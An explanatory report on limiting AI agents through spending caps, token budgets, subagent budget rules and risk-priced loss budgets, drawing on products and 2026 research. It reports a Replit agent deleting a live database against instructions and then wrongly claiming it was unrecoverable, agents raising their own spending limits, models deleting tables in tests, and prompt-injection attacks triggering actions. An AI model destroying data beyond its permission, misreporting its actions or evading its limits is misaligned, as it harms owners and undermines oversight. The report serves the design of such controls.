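The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in the summer of 2026. Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, describes a main wallet for the account's owner and a virtual wallet for each agent. The owner can give a virtual wallet an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. Papper argues that a small limit gives the agent more freedom, because ten dollars is enough to try many services that cost a few cents each and gives the owner less to worry about than 1,000 dollars would. Anyone who reaches the limit can ask an authorised person to raise it. At the time of the announcement, customers could only reserve a username, and payments were due in the following months.

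Coinbase announced its Agent Controls, which cover trading, on November 11, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The Paypers lists a maximum size for each trade, a 24-hour limit on total trading, and an "auto-stop" that halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. A control over which kinds of product the agent may trade is due later.

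In India, the payments company Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet the same month. Kawale (2026) reports in *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* that users add money and set a budget and rules for spending it. The agent never sees their card or bank details, and for now it can only pay bills.

The table compares these products with AP2's mandates. A dash means that the published descriptions mention no specific limit of that kind.

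| Product | Amount | Payee | Number of payments | Time | Type of purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare Wallets | allowance, maximum per payment | approved merchants | – | allowance can be weekly | – |
| Coinbase Agent Controls | maximum per trade, total volume, percentage loss | – | – | volume counted over 24 hours | crypto, shares or derivatives (planned) |
| Cashfree Wallet | prepaid balance, budget | sellers on Cashfree's network | – | – | bills only, for now |
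| AP2 mandates | range per payment, total budget | approved payees | maximum number of uses | expiry date | named items and quantities |

The maximum number of uses comes from a description of AP2 by Eco, a payments company.

All four limit more than the amount an agent can spend, though some of the other limits are weak. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare's spending limits and merchant list are optional, so an owner could set an allowance and nothing else. Cashfree is already testing payments for travel, food and groceries, so its restriction to bills may not last.

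The extra limits matter because a spending cap can't block a bad payment without also blocking a good one of the same size. If the boiler firm's payments agent accepts a forged invoice, a $500 budget limits the loss to $500. A list of approved suppliers would stop the payment, unless the forger had got onto the list. But with only the list, the agent could still pay a genuine supplier ten times too much.

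A payment also has to pass every check separately. An agent that has spent only 3 dollars of a 500-dollar allowance still can't pay a merchant that the merchant list rules out. Even for money, which suits a single budget better than anything else an agent handles, these companies combine the budget with rules that apply however much of it is left.

When each payee has a separate limit, the total an agent can spend rises with every payee added. Dakota, a payments company, lets a customer give each payee its own budget. If ten suppliers each have a budget of 500 dollars, the agent can spend 5,000 dollars, and an eleventh supplier with the same budget raises that to 5,500 even though nobody has approved a larger total. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the customer also limits the total amount or the number of payments across all payees.

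### Why money suits a budget

A system can total payments by simple addition, whatever they were for and whichever agent made them, whereas privacy researchers had to prove that epsilons, their measure of privacy loss, add. The seller states the price before the agent pays, so the system knows the exact charge in advance. Banks and payment companies already keep a ledger of settled payments, and they can refuse a payment that exceeds the available funds.

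Both the ledger and the limits can be kept where the agent can't change them. Coinbase keeps its trading limits on its own servers, according to The Paypers, and users change them through an account protected by a password and a second login step. Coinbase also lets users of its wallet for x402 payments set limits per call and per session, which agents can't change. These agents can send money only to services that accept x402. But limits aren't always protected from agents, and researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found in late 2026 that agents could raise their own.

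Prepayment makes the guarantee even simpler. Maier reports that Coinbase compares its payment system to a gift card rather than a full bank account. Suppose the boiler firm puts 500 dollars in a prepaid wallet, and the agent can't borrow or add funds. Then no mistake or manipulation can make the firm lose more than 500 dollars through payments from that wallet. Like epsilon, the 500 dollars is an upper bound, and the actual loss is usually smaller because most payments buy something. If the agent pays 200 dollars for a pump worth 200, it uses 200 dollars of the budget but the firm loses nothing. If it pays 500 for the same pump, the firm loses 300.

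Trading shows how much this guarantee depends on what the cap counts. An agent that buys and sells the same 100 dollars of bitcoin five times has traded 1,000 dollars but may have lost only a few. Conversely, an agent can make one small trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, and lose money on it for weeks. The auto-stop measures losses, which are closer to what the owner cares about. But it triggers only after losses have happened, and a sudden fall in prices could take a portfolio well past a 5% threshold first. Stopping the agent from placing trades also doesn't prevent its existing holdings from falling further.

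Spending under a weekly cap can still add up over time. Papper suggests a budget of 100 dollars a week for an employee's AI use, which allows 5,200 dollars a year. A weekly reset is much less worrying for money than for privacy, because the owner can see last week's spending and change the limit. But a thief who takes a little each week may go unnoticed for a long time.

An agent can exceed its budget by submitting several payments at once, even if the cap works for payments made one at a time. Suppose the payments agent has 500 dollars left and submits three payments of 200 dollars together. If the system checks each against the balance before recording any of them, all three pass and the agent spends 600. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) raises this problem and notes that Cloudflare hadn't published how its allowance would handle it. The usual fix is for the system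 to reserve the money when it approves each payment, so it checks the second against 300 dollars and the third against 100. A prepaid balance gives the same protection if the wallet can't go below zero.

InfoQ also points out that Cloudflare's three controls can't express a relationship between payments. A company might want its agent to avoid paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour, or to get approval before buying from a new merchant. Both rules depend on what the agent has already done and why, which a running total doesn't record.

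Refusing a payment can also do harm. A scheduled payment that goes over budget may not fail until the day it is due, leaving a supplier unpaid. Dakota tells developers to check the remaining budget before scheduling anything, since otherwise they learn of the problem days later. If the failed payment were the boiler firm's insurance premium, the cap could cost the firm far more than it saved.

### Caps on usage take effect later

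A cap on payments can block a payment that would exceed it, but a cap on an agent's running costs usually can't block the call that goes over. Ye and Tan explain in presenting their Agent Contracts that a system can't count the tokens a language model call has used until the call finishes. An agent with 1,000 tokens left can start a call that uses 20,000, and the system can only block the next one. In the worst case, an agent that makes one call at a time overshoots its budget by the size of its largest call, and ten agents that share a budget and work in parallel could overshoot by ten such calls.

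Developers can reduce the overshoot by setting a maximum length for each answer. They could also calculate each call's highest possible cost in advance and refuse any call that might exceed the remaining budget, but this would block many calls that would have stayed within it. Caps on the number of calls avoid this problem because developers know before a call starts that it will count as one.

An Agent Contract limits several resources at once. Ye and Tan's example values include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars of external cost. Reaching the limit on any one of them ends the contract, so this is a vector budget. They also summarise it in one number, the largest fraction that the agent has used of any limit:

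$$\text{utilisation} = \max\left(\frac{\text{time used}}{\text{time allowed}},\ \max_i \frac{c_i}{b_i}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the amount used of resource $i$ and $b_i$ is its limit. An agent that has used 30% of its tokens, 80% of its calls and half its time scores 0.8. Unlike a weighted sum, this number doesn't let the agent trade one resource for another. Using fewer tokens won't bring the 0.8 down, and the agent still has to stop when its calls run out. It works well as a warning light, but it gives no exchange rate between tokens and calls.

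Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With contracts, the agents used 90% fewer tokens. They solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0% without contracts, a difference that could be due to chance. The enforced limit of 50,000 tokens per problem doesn't explain the savings, because the average run used 3,461 tokens and the reported variance implies that no run used more than about 30,000. The savings must have come from the other terms of the contract, under which the agents had three rounds of work instead of six and received repeated updates on their remaining budget.

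### Dividing a budget among subagents

A common rule for handing work to subagents, called attenuation, is that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from agent to agent. Attenuation alone doesn't keep total spending within a budget. If the boiler firm's office agent has 500 dollars and creates two subagents with 500 dollars each, neither subagent has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 1,000 dollars.

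Ye and Tan add a conservation rule. For every resource $r$, the budgets $b_j$ given to the subagents must satisfy

$$\sum_j b_j^{(r)} \le B^{(r)},$$

where $B^{(r)}$ is the parent's budget. A subagent can divide its own share further under the same rule, so the total stays within the original budget however many levels there are.

One suggestion is to hold back 10 to 15% of the budget as a reserve and divide the rest among subagents equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve, and divides the other 90,000 among three subagents in the ratio 3:2:1, so they get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 go back into the reserve, which then holds 30,000 for any subagent that needs more.

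In a test with 50 research tasks and three agents working in sequence, the budgets given to the agents never added up to more than the total allowed. However, in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The total limit was 100,000 tokens, so a 15% reserve would not cover the 16,000-token overrun. Usage caps therefore keep the budgets agents receive strictly within the total, but only roughly limit how much the agents use.

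Payments don't have that problem, because the system can check each one in advance. But AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents, so a firm whose shopping agent uses subagents would have to divide the money among them itself.

### Trust measured in money

Thyfronitis Litos and Zindros (2017), in *Trust Is Risk*, take the monetary view further than any of these products by defining trust as the money one stands to lose. If Alice puts 10 dollars of bitcoin in an account that either she or Bob can empty, her direct trust in Bob is 10 dollars.

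Trust can also be indirect. Suppose Alice shares 10 dollars with Bob in this way and 3 dollars with Carol, and Bob shares 6 dollars of his own with Carol. If Carol turns out to be dishonest, she can take 3 dollars from Alice and 6 from Bob. Bob can then make up his loss by taking 6 dollars from the account he shares with Alice. Alice's trust in Carol is therefore

$$3 + \min(10, 6) = 9 \text{ dollars}.$$

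This is the maximum flow from Alice to Carol, the most that could pass between them if each shared account were a pipe with a fixed capacity. If Bob shared 50 dollars with Carol instead of 6, the maximum flow would rise only to 13 dollars, because that is all Alice has put in. Carol can't raise it by inventing friends who vouch for her, because vouching takes real money.

A purchase can count against the same budget. Suppose Alice is willing to risk 9 dollars on Carol and wants to pay her 4 dollars in advance for goods. She first takes back the 3 dollars she shares with Carol and 5 of the 10 she shares with Bob. The maximum flow falls to 5 dollars, so she still has 9 dollars at risk after paying the 4.

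This is a scalar budget for trust, and it works because the only harm it covers is someone taking money from an account. For the boiler firm, it would give sensible results for the payments agent. But the records agent can't withdraw anything, so the firm's direct trust in it would be zero dollars, even though the agent can read every customer's file.

### Cheap actions with expensive results

In July 2025, The Register reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without his permission. The agent also wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

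None of the payment caps described above would have applied to the deletion, because it had no payee and no price. A usage cap would have counted it as very little usage, because a command to delete a database can be a few words long. If the command takes 20 tokens, it uses 0.02% of a 100,000-token budget, while reading a long, harmless manual could use all of it. Lowering the cap wouldn't have helped much, since a cap low enough to prevent a 20-token command would have stopped the agent from doing any work.

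Even for payments, the amount can be a poor measure of the damage. One dollar sent to a company under sanctions could cause more trouble than 400 dollars spent on the wrong pump. The payments company Circle therefore screens transfers of any size from its agent wallets against sanctions rules. A small first payment could also commit the boiler firm to a long contract.

An Agent Contract's list of permitted tools, which is separate from its resource limits, could have prevented a deletion like the one Lemkin suffered. For the budget itself to prevent it, the owner would have to base the charge for an action on the damage it would likely cause, perhaps after allowing for what a backup could recover.

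## How can an agent's actions be priced against one loss budget?

Under a loss budget, each action an agent takes uses up part of the budget according to the damage it might do, so deleting a database can use up more than buying a $400 pump. Several designs from 2026 estimate that damage with methods from insurance and finance. The idea is older than AI agents, and an early version was meant to limit how many secrets the US government lost.

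### Rationing access to secrets

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, reviewed the rules for classified information in 2004 and found them so rigid that many people worked around them. For example, the military treated images from Predator drones over Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised rules, according to Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004).

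JASON suggested that the government first decide how much loss it would accept, such as a certain number of secret and top secret documents a year. None of the limits could be zero, because every operation carries some risk. Agencies would then share more information until they reached their limits. "We actually want to maximize information flow," the panel wrote. An agency that stayed far below its limit would be sharing too little.

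This plan needs an estimate of the risk each time someone sees a document. In an example quoted by The Washington Times (2004), showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy. JASON also proposed measuring risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. But Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* that JASON gave no method for calculating the number of tokens for any other kind of access.

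Cheng's team, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, proposed a method of their own. They multiply the value of a document by the probability that the reader will leak it. In their example the value rises tenfold with each level of sensitivity, so a level 5 document is worth 100,000 units. The probability depends on how far the document's level exceeds the reader's clearance. Leaving aside accidental leaks, which they estimate separately, the example gives these risks for a level 5 document:

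| Reader's clearance | Probability of a leak | Risk in units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 5 | 5.6% | 5,600 |
| Level 4 | 20.9% | 20,900 |
| Level 3 | nearly 100% | 100,000 |

Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access rule rests on a guess. Their example settings give even the most trusted reader a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, a figure that shouldn't be taken literally. The probabilities are more credible for ranking requests than as measurements, but a budget requires adding them up as if they were measurements.

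The system allows any request whose risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses any request above a "hard boundary". For requests in between, employees can draw on a personal line of risk credit to cover the risk above the soft boundary. If that boundary is 6,000 units, the level 4 reader uses 14,900 units of credit. Employees who achieve a lot with the risks they take could receive more credit, or employees could trade risk units among themselves.

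The sum of all the credit lines limits only the risk the organisation charges for, although Cheng and colleagues write that total risk always stays below that sum. An employee could read any number of documents just under the soft boundary without using any credit. Cheng and colleagues' prototype avoids this problem by deducting the whole estimated risk of each query from the employee's share of an organisation-wide cap.

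### Probability times damage

The same formula works for agents. If harm $i$ has probability $p_i$ and would cause damage $d_i$, the expected loss is

$$R = \sum_i p_i d_i.$$

*Delegation Risk*, an online framework for managing AI systems, applies it to a research assistant made of three agents, with a budget of 2,000 dollars a month:

| Agent | Harm | Probability | Damage (dollars) | Expected loss (dollars) |
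| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summariser | misreports a paper | 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
| Summariser | leaks private data | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 |
| Code deployer | releases faulty code | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Code deployer | releases malicious code | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Coordinator | sends a task to the wrong agent | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Coordinator | grants too many permissions | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 |

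The total is 1,770 dollars, so the assistant fits the budget. The table also shows that halving the rate of faulty releases would help more than adding a check that catches 99% of malicious code, because it would reduce expected loss by 500 dollars instead of 99.

Expected losses add up exactly even when the harms have a common cause, which makes them convenient for a ledger. But in this table a million-dollar breach counts the same as a misreported paper, because each adds 100 dollars of expected loss. A company that could survive many misreported papers might not survive the breach. Probability escrow, covered in section 5, addresses this by budgeting the chance of a disaster rather than its expected loss.

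The total also depends heavily on probabilities that are hard to measure. If the chance of malicious code were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the expected loss from it would be $1,000 and the total would be $2,670, well over the budget. A few hundred releases would be too few to tell those two probabilities apart.

### The irreversibility budget

Mohammadi proposes charging each action for an unusually bad outcome instead of the average one. The charge to the irreversibility budget is the 95th percentile of the action's residual loss, the amount that the loss stays within 95% of the time. Residual loss is what remains after refunds, cancellations and repairs, so it is almost zero for a cancelled draft order but may be large for a signed long-term contract.

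The main example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and the company accepts a loss of up to 250,000 dollars per trading day. On average the company can recover 75% of an order's price, so it loses 25%. The 95th percentile of the loss is 52% of the price. An order for 30,000 dollars therefore has an average loss of 7,500 dollars, but its charge is the 95th percentile loss of 15,600 dollars.

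An order goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes the order. A trusted registry works out what type of action it is from the tool and the request, and ignores any label the agent gives it. If several types could fit, the registry picks the most expensive.
2. A trusted pricing service calculates the charge.
3. The system checks the charge against three ledgers: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to, and one for the tenant, which here is the company. If the charge fits in all three, the system reserves that amount in all of them at once, so two agents can't claim the same remaining budget.
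4. When the order goes through, the system confirms the reservation. If the agent cancels the order, the amount becomes available again.

If the charge exceeds what is left in the budget, the system refuses the order or asks a person to approve it. An approval doesn't raise the budget. Instead, the system records the extra risk in a separate account that auditors can inspect, so the company can tell the risks it chose from the ones its controls missed.

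Mohammadi simulated this company 300 times. For most of the simulated day, each agent rarely proposed an order. Then a supplier's prices jumped, and for 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps every agent was 100 times as likely to propose one. In one version of the company, the only checks were local limits on the size of each order and how often each agent could buy. These checks approved every order, and losses exceeded the loss limit in all 300 runs, averaging about $600,000, or 2.4 times the limit. With the budget, losses never exceeded the limit and averaged about $120,000.

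That average follows from the charges. Each 30,000-dollar order is charged at 15,600 dollars, so the budget allows 16 of them. The average loss is 7,500 dollars per order, or 120,000 dollars for all 16.

The local checks were enough when the company had ten agents. With 200 agents, losses under those checks reached 9.7 times the limit, and with 1,000 they reached 48 times the limit, or about $12 million. Under the budget, losses stayed at about half the limit as the company added agents.

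A simpler control would stop all the agents once reported losses reached $250,000. In the simulation, this worked almost as well when losses were reported instantly, letting them reach 1.03 times the limit. But when reports arrived 50 time steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders.

In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, the budget also allowed 1.8 times as much buying as a cap on the total price of orders, because a refundable purchase used little of the budget. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of purchase were more alike.

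The budget stopped the burst, letting through only 14% of its orders, but ordinary orders afterwards had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 more actions per period restored later activity to 93% but added 75,000 dollars of recorded risk. Giving each workflow its own budget also helped. When one workflow misbehaved, another that was working normally completed 89% of its work, up from 48% when they shared a single ledger.

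### When the charges are wrong

These results depend on correct charges. When Mohammadi halved every charge, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. With the original charges and a doubled budget, they exceeded it in 33%. Underestimating every charge by half is equivalent to doubling the budget, because either lets the agents do twice as much.

Charging too much is safer than charging too little, but it can make the agents useless. When charges were four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed spending went through. The owner would notice that quickly, but would have no warning that charges were too low until losses occurred.

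False labels did more damage. When a group of agents got final transfers registered as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The registry exists to prevent this mislabeling, so the test shows what happens if someone gets past it. Section 7 covers attempts to manipulate the charges.

The hardest failure to fix involved correlated losses. In this test, the event that made everyone buy also made orders harder to undo, so the company recovered only 25% of their price instead of 75%. The average loss on these orders was 75% of the price, but the ledger still charged 52%. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger showed no problem. Raising the charges during the burst worked only if the system detected the burst almost at once. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs went over the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than doing nothing.

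Mohammadi also looked for shared behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one test, a single malicious instruction planted in shared material triggered the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it, although the agents had different tasks. This supports the assumption that many agents can make the same mistake together. It doesn't show how large the losses would be, and the simulation's prices and recovery rates are invented.

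### The Actuarial Action Interface

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows from insurance. Its Actuarial Action Interface sits between the agent and its tools and sorts every action into one of seven classes. Four of these classes have a safe default, a weaker action that the system takes if the budget can't cover the original.

| Class | Example | Charge | Safe default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
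| Read only | count the rows in a table | none | – |
| Additive write | add a row | none | – |
| Small payment | give store credit below a fixed cap | none | – |
| Modifying write | change a customer's address | yes | show the change without making it |
| Destructive | delete a table | yes | record the request |
| Large payment | give a refund above the cap | yes | draft it for a person to approve |
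| External commitment | email a customer | yes | pass it to a person |

An action that fits several classes goes into the one that is hardest to insure. A payment that also commits the firm to an outside party counts as an external commitment, because the firm can't reverse the commitment on its own. The cap that separates small payments from large ones stays the same however big the budget is, because a cap that rose with the budget could make large refunds free.

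Reading also uses none of the loss budget, even if the boiler firm's records agent reads every customer's file. Reads count only toward a separate read budget for privacy. Chen leaves the question of how to price privacy to later work.

The charge for an action is the extra risk compared with its safe default. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, the charge for action $a$ with safe default $a^0$ is

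$$c(a) = \rho(L^{a}) - \rho(L^{a^0}),$$

where $L$ is the eventual loss and $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into one number. Suppose paying an invoice carries a risk of 300 dollars because the invoice may be forged, while leaving the payment as a draft carries a risk of 40 dollars in late fees. Paying then costs 260 dollars of budget. The contract fixes the safe default beforehand, so the agent's operator can't pick a dangerous one to make the difference look small.

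The system then quotes a charge for the requested action, with a margin for error. If the budget can cover the charge, the system reserves the amount and issues a token for that one action. Before carrying out the action, it checks whether anything relevant has changed since the quote and, if so, must quote again. If it can't determine which action the agent is requesting, it finds up to five plausible interpretations and records the highest of their charges as the reserve for that failed request.

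Chen's system doesn't immediately return the reserve when an action turns out to be harmless, so the budget runs out sooner than the actual losses require. In exchange, the true charges can't add up to more than the starting budget, as long as every estimated charge is at least as large as the true one and the system refuses any action it can't cover. If there is a 95% probability that all the estimated charges are high enough, this guarantee holds with 95% probability. Chen proves this, but had not yet checked on held-out data how often the estimates are high enough.

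### A small increase that allowed deletions

Chen tested the interface on a database. Three language models each produced 30 sequences of proposed actions for each of four tasks, 360 in all. Chen then replayed the same sequences under different budgets.

| Budget | Average loss (dollars) | Sequences with a destructive action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,250 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | 153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | 227 | 0% |
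| 6,500 | 947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | 948 | 53.3% |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, more than quadrupled the average loss because deleting a table has a charge of about 6,400. A budget below that amount effectively prohibits deleting tables, and a budget just above it permits one deletion. Raising the budget further to 8,000 changed almost nothing, because the 1,600 left after a deletion was too little for any other action with a charge, all of which had charges above 5,500.

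Here the increase gave the agent a new kind of power, rather than slightly more freedom of the same kind. An owner couldn't see this from the number 6,500 alone and would need to know which actions each budget allows.

Even the ban is easily undone. If someone lowered the charge for a deletion by 3%, from 6,400 to about 6,200, the budget of 6,250 would no longer prevent it. The order of actions matters as well. With a budget of 6,500, an agent could delete a table as its first action, but not after making a change charged at 5,750. That makes little sense as a safety rule, since the table is equally valuable in both cases.

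As the budget rises, an agent's authority grows in smaller jumps when no single action dominates. In Chen's simulation of customer refunds, a budget of 289 released half of the agent's authority, weighted by the importance of each action, and 867 released 90%. For the database, releasing half took a budget of 6,457, about 22 times as much. A budget that is generous for one agent may therefore allow another to do almost nothing.

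An agent won't necessarily make a deletion that its budget permits. In a live test with a budget of 6,500 units, each of two GPT models deleted an in-use table in all five of its runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of its five runs and never requested the deletion in the other three. With a budget of 500 units, the interface prevented the loss in all 30 runs across three models and two tasks.

### Why percentile charges don't add up

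Finance calls Mohammadi's 95th-percentile charge the 95% value-at-risk. It can be badly misleading for rare losses. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing 1,000 dollars and otherwise loses nothing. It loses nothing at least 95% of the time, so its value-at-risk is zero. If an agent takes two such actions and they are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%.$$

That is more than 5%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 1,000 dollars. But the ledger adds the two actions' separate values-at-risk, which are both zero, and records zero. It would also record zero for a hundred such actions, although they would lose 4,000 dollars on average. Deleting the boiler firm's customer database would also be recorded as zero if the backup had only a 1% chance of failing.

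Expected shortfall avoids this by taking the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the action above, that worst 5% consists of the 4% chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a 1% chance of losing nothing, which averages 800 dollars. The table compares the measures, in dollars:

| Measure | One action | Two independent actions | Two actions that always fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 40 | 80 | 80 |
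| 95% value-at-risk | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 800 | 1,032 | 1,600 |

Expected shortfall is subadditive, so the risk of several actions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. A ledger based on it can therefore add the charges safely without knowing how the losses are related. If the charges for two actions add up to 1,600 dollars, that total overstates their combined risk if they are independent and matches it if they fail together.

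The difference is larger for a fleet. Suppose 50 agents each take one of these actions. If the losses are independent, the value-at-risk is 4,000 dollars and the expected shortfall is about 5,400 dollars. If one event would make all 50 fail together, there is a 4% chance of losing 50,000 dollars. The expected shortfall rises to 40,000 dollars, but the value-at-risk falls to zero, which makes the more dangerous fleet look safer.

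Mohammadi's simulation did not have this problem because every order in it loses something. Larger and smaller losses averaged out over many orders, so adding percentiles overstated the total rather than understating it. Mohammadi acknowledges that value-at-risk isn't subadditive, and used it because company risk managers know it and it takes little compute to simulate. The irreversibility budget could use expected shortfall instead.

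But switching to expected shortfall wouldn't have prevented the failure with correlated losses. At the simulation's normal recovery rates, an order's expected shortfall is about 60% of its price, while the average loss during the burst was 75%. Expected shortfall allows for many losses arriving together, but not for an event that makes each loss larger than estimated.

### Stricter percentiles and changing estimates

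Chen offers another way to make percentile charges add up, by dividing the permitted chance of error among the actions. If the total charge must cover the total loss with 95% probability, the chances that individual charges are too low may add up to at most 5%. Split equally between two actions, that allows each charge a 2.5% chance of being too low. A 4% chance of loss exceeds this limit, so each action is charged 1,000 dollars and the pair 2,000. The 95% guarantee holds whether or not the losses are related.

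The charge for each action rises with the number of actions. If Mohammadi's purchasing agents shared the 5% among 50 orders, each charge would have to hold with 99.9% probability. The charge would rise from 52% to about 76% of the order's price, so the same budget would cover about a third less buying. With 1,000 actions, each charge would have to hold with 99.995% probability, and few companies have enough data to estimate a charge at that level.

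Expected shortfall has a different problem when an agent acts over several steps. Suppose the office agent can sign one of two contracts. The steady contract is certain to lose 2,100 dollars. The loss on the risky contract depends on a coin toss tomorrow. If the coin lands heads, the contract has a 1% chance of losing 10,000 dollars, and if it lands tails, the contract is certain to lose 2,000 dollars.

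Tomorrow, the risky contract will have an expected shortfall of 2,000 dollars whichever way the coin lands, so it will look better than the steady one. Today, however, it looks worse, because its worst 5% of cases combine a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000 dollars with a 4.5% chance of losing 2,000, for an average loss of 2,800. A system that used expected shortfall could therefore reject the risky contract today even though it would prefer that contract tomorrow whichever way the coin landed.

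Chen therefore requires a time-consistent measure, which can't reverse itself in this way. The system starts from the last step and works backwards, turning the risk at each step into a number before considering the step before it. The measure Chen uses as a reference is the entropic risk

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln E\left[e^{\gamma L}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how heavily large losses count. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the action with a 4% chance of losing 1,000 dollars has a risk of 66 dollars, and two independent ones have exactly twice that, about 133. But if the two always fail together, the risk is 228, so simply adding the charges would be too low. Chen's remedy is to base each charge on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's earlier actions. The system then has to know how the losses are related, which expected shortfall doesn't require.

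### A budget for the worst cases

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, tested TAS, a method that gives an agent one budget for a whole task and counts the worst outcomes of each step against it. Before each step, TAS generates several possible outputs of the proposed action and scores each for danger, using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the worst scores, giving more weight to the highest. Suppose the two worst outputs score 10 and 30. Expected shortfall, which weights them equally, would be 20. If TAS gives the 30 twice the weight of the 10, its result is about 23.

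The step may go ahead if the result fits the remaining budget. Otherwise, TAS returns to the state before the step and looks for another action. After a few failed attempts, typically three, it gives a safe standard reply and ends the task. When a step goes ahead, TAS deducts the score of the output the agent actually produced from the budget.

Pan and colleagues tested agents built on four language models, in tasks where attackers inserted malicious instructions. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 77% to 45% when the instructions were in the user's request, and from 49% to 30% when they were in material the agent read. The agents did about as well on ordinary tasks with the defence as without it.

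They also tried replacing the weighted average of the worst scores with a plain average of all of them. Attacks through the user's request then succeeded 79% of the time, no better than with no defence, because most outputs were harmless and a few dangerous ones barely changed the average. But a plain average is also lower, so if the budget stayed the same, the limit was effectively looser, and the comparison may exaggerate how much the choice of measure matters.

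The budget is measured in the scoring system's units, and a value of about 20 worked best. Those units don't correspond to amounts of money, so an owner couldn't derive the budget from a loss the firm can afford.

Deducting only what happened also lets an agent repeat a risky action without using up its budget, as long as the bad outcome doesn't occur. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of producing an output that scores 1,000, every other output scores zero, and the budget is 1,000. TAS allows the action and usually deducts nothing, so the agent can try again. Over 50 attempts, there is an 87% chance that the dangerous output appears. TAS stops the agent once it does, so the total is still limited. A ledger that reserved the expected shortfall of 800 and never returned it would allow only one attempt, limiting the chance of the dangerous output to 4%.

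TAS also can't score an output it never generates. If a step produces a disastrous output 1% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time. TAS would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of generating it at least once, and about 30,000 if the output occurred once in 10,000 tries.

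## Can the chance of a disaster be budgeted like privacy loss?

A system can limit an agent to, say, a 1% chance of causing a disaster during a task, and deduct each dangerous action's estimated chance from that limit. These deductions add up as reliably as privacy losses do. The estimates are much harder to get right, because a privacy loss follows from noise that the system adds, while the chance that an email leads to disaster depends on the outside world.

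Molly Wang of Imperial Business School proposed an allowance of this kind in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (September 2026). The method, Progressive Risk Vesting, is for harms so bad that the average loss is a poor guide. The owner defines which outcomes are disasters, and the budget limits the chance that any of them happens.

### When the charge falls due

Wang's example is a coding agent that has to repair a live service. It creates subagents to find the fault and draft fixes, and they may create more. Most of them work on a disposable copy of the code. Nothing can go badly wrong until one of them tries to deploy its fix or read a password.

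The subagents that only explore form a sandbox tree. They use none of the risk allowance, because outside controls make the disaster impossible with the tools they hold. A copy of the code with no network connection is one such control. The agents that receive power to do something irreversible form a second, smaller tree, the authority tree. A program called the governor handles each request to join it:

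1. A subagent requests an action, or a tool that could cause the disaster. The governor fixes the details so that nobody can change them after approval.
2. The governor applies fixed rules, such as a list of banned destinations, and refuses any request that breaks one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the action causes a disaster. The subagent can't certify its own request.
4. If the remaining allowance covers that figure, the governor deducts it and permits the action once. Otherwise, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.

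Once the governor releases an action, it never returns the charge, even if all goes well, and a retry needs a new charge. A person's approval doesn't exempt an action from the charge, because the approved request goes back through the same steps. If a subagent gets a tool for an hour instead of permission for one action, the charge must cover everything it might do with the tool in that hour.

The owner's definition of a disaster determines where the sandbox ends. Drafting a bank transfer is harmless until something sends it. But if the boiler firm considers any improper look at a customer's file a disaster, even opening a file must count against the records agent's budget.

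The governor could instead charge for every subagent at its creation, but that would use up the allowance on subagents that never do anything dangerous. Wang simulated 200,000 tasks in which a parent created several candidates, scored them imperfectly and activated the one with the best score. With an allowance of 5% and charges of 1% each, charging at creation limited the parent to five candidates. Charging at activation removed that limit. The best number of candidates was then 14, after subtracting the cost of computing, and the average result was 5.75% better.

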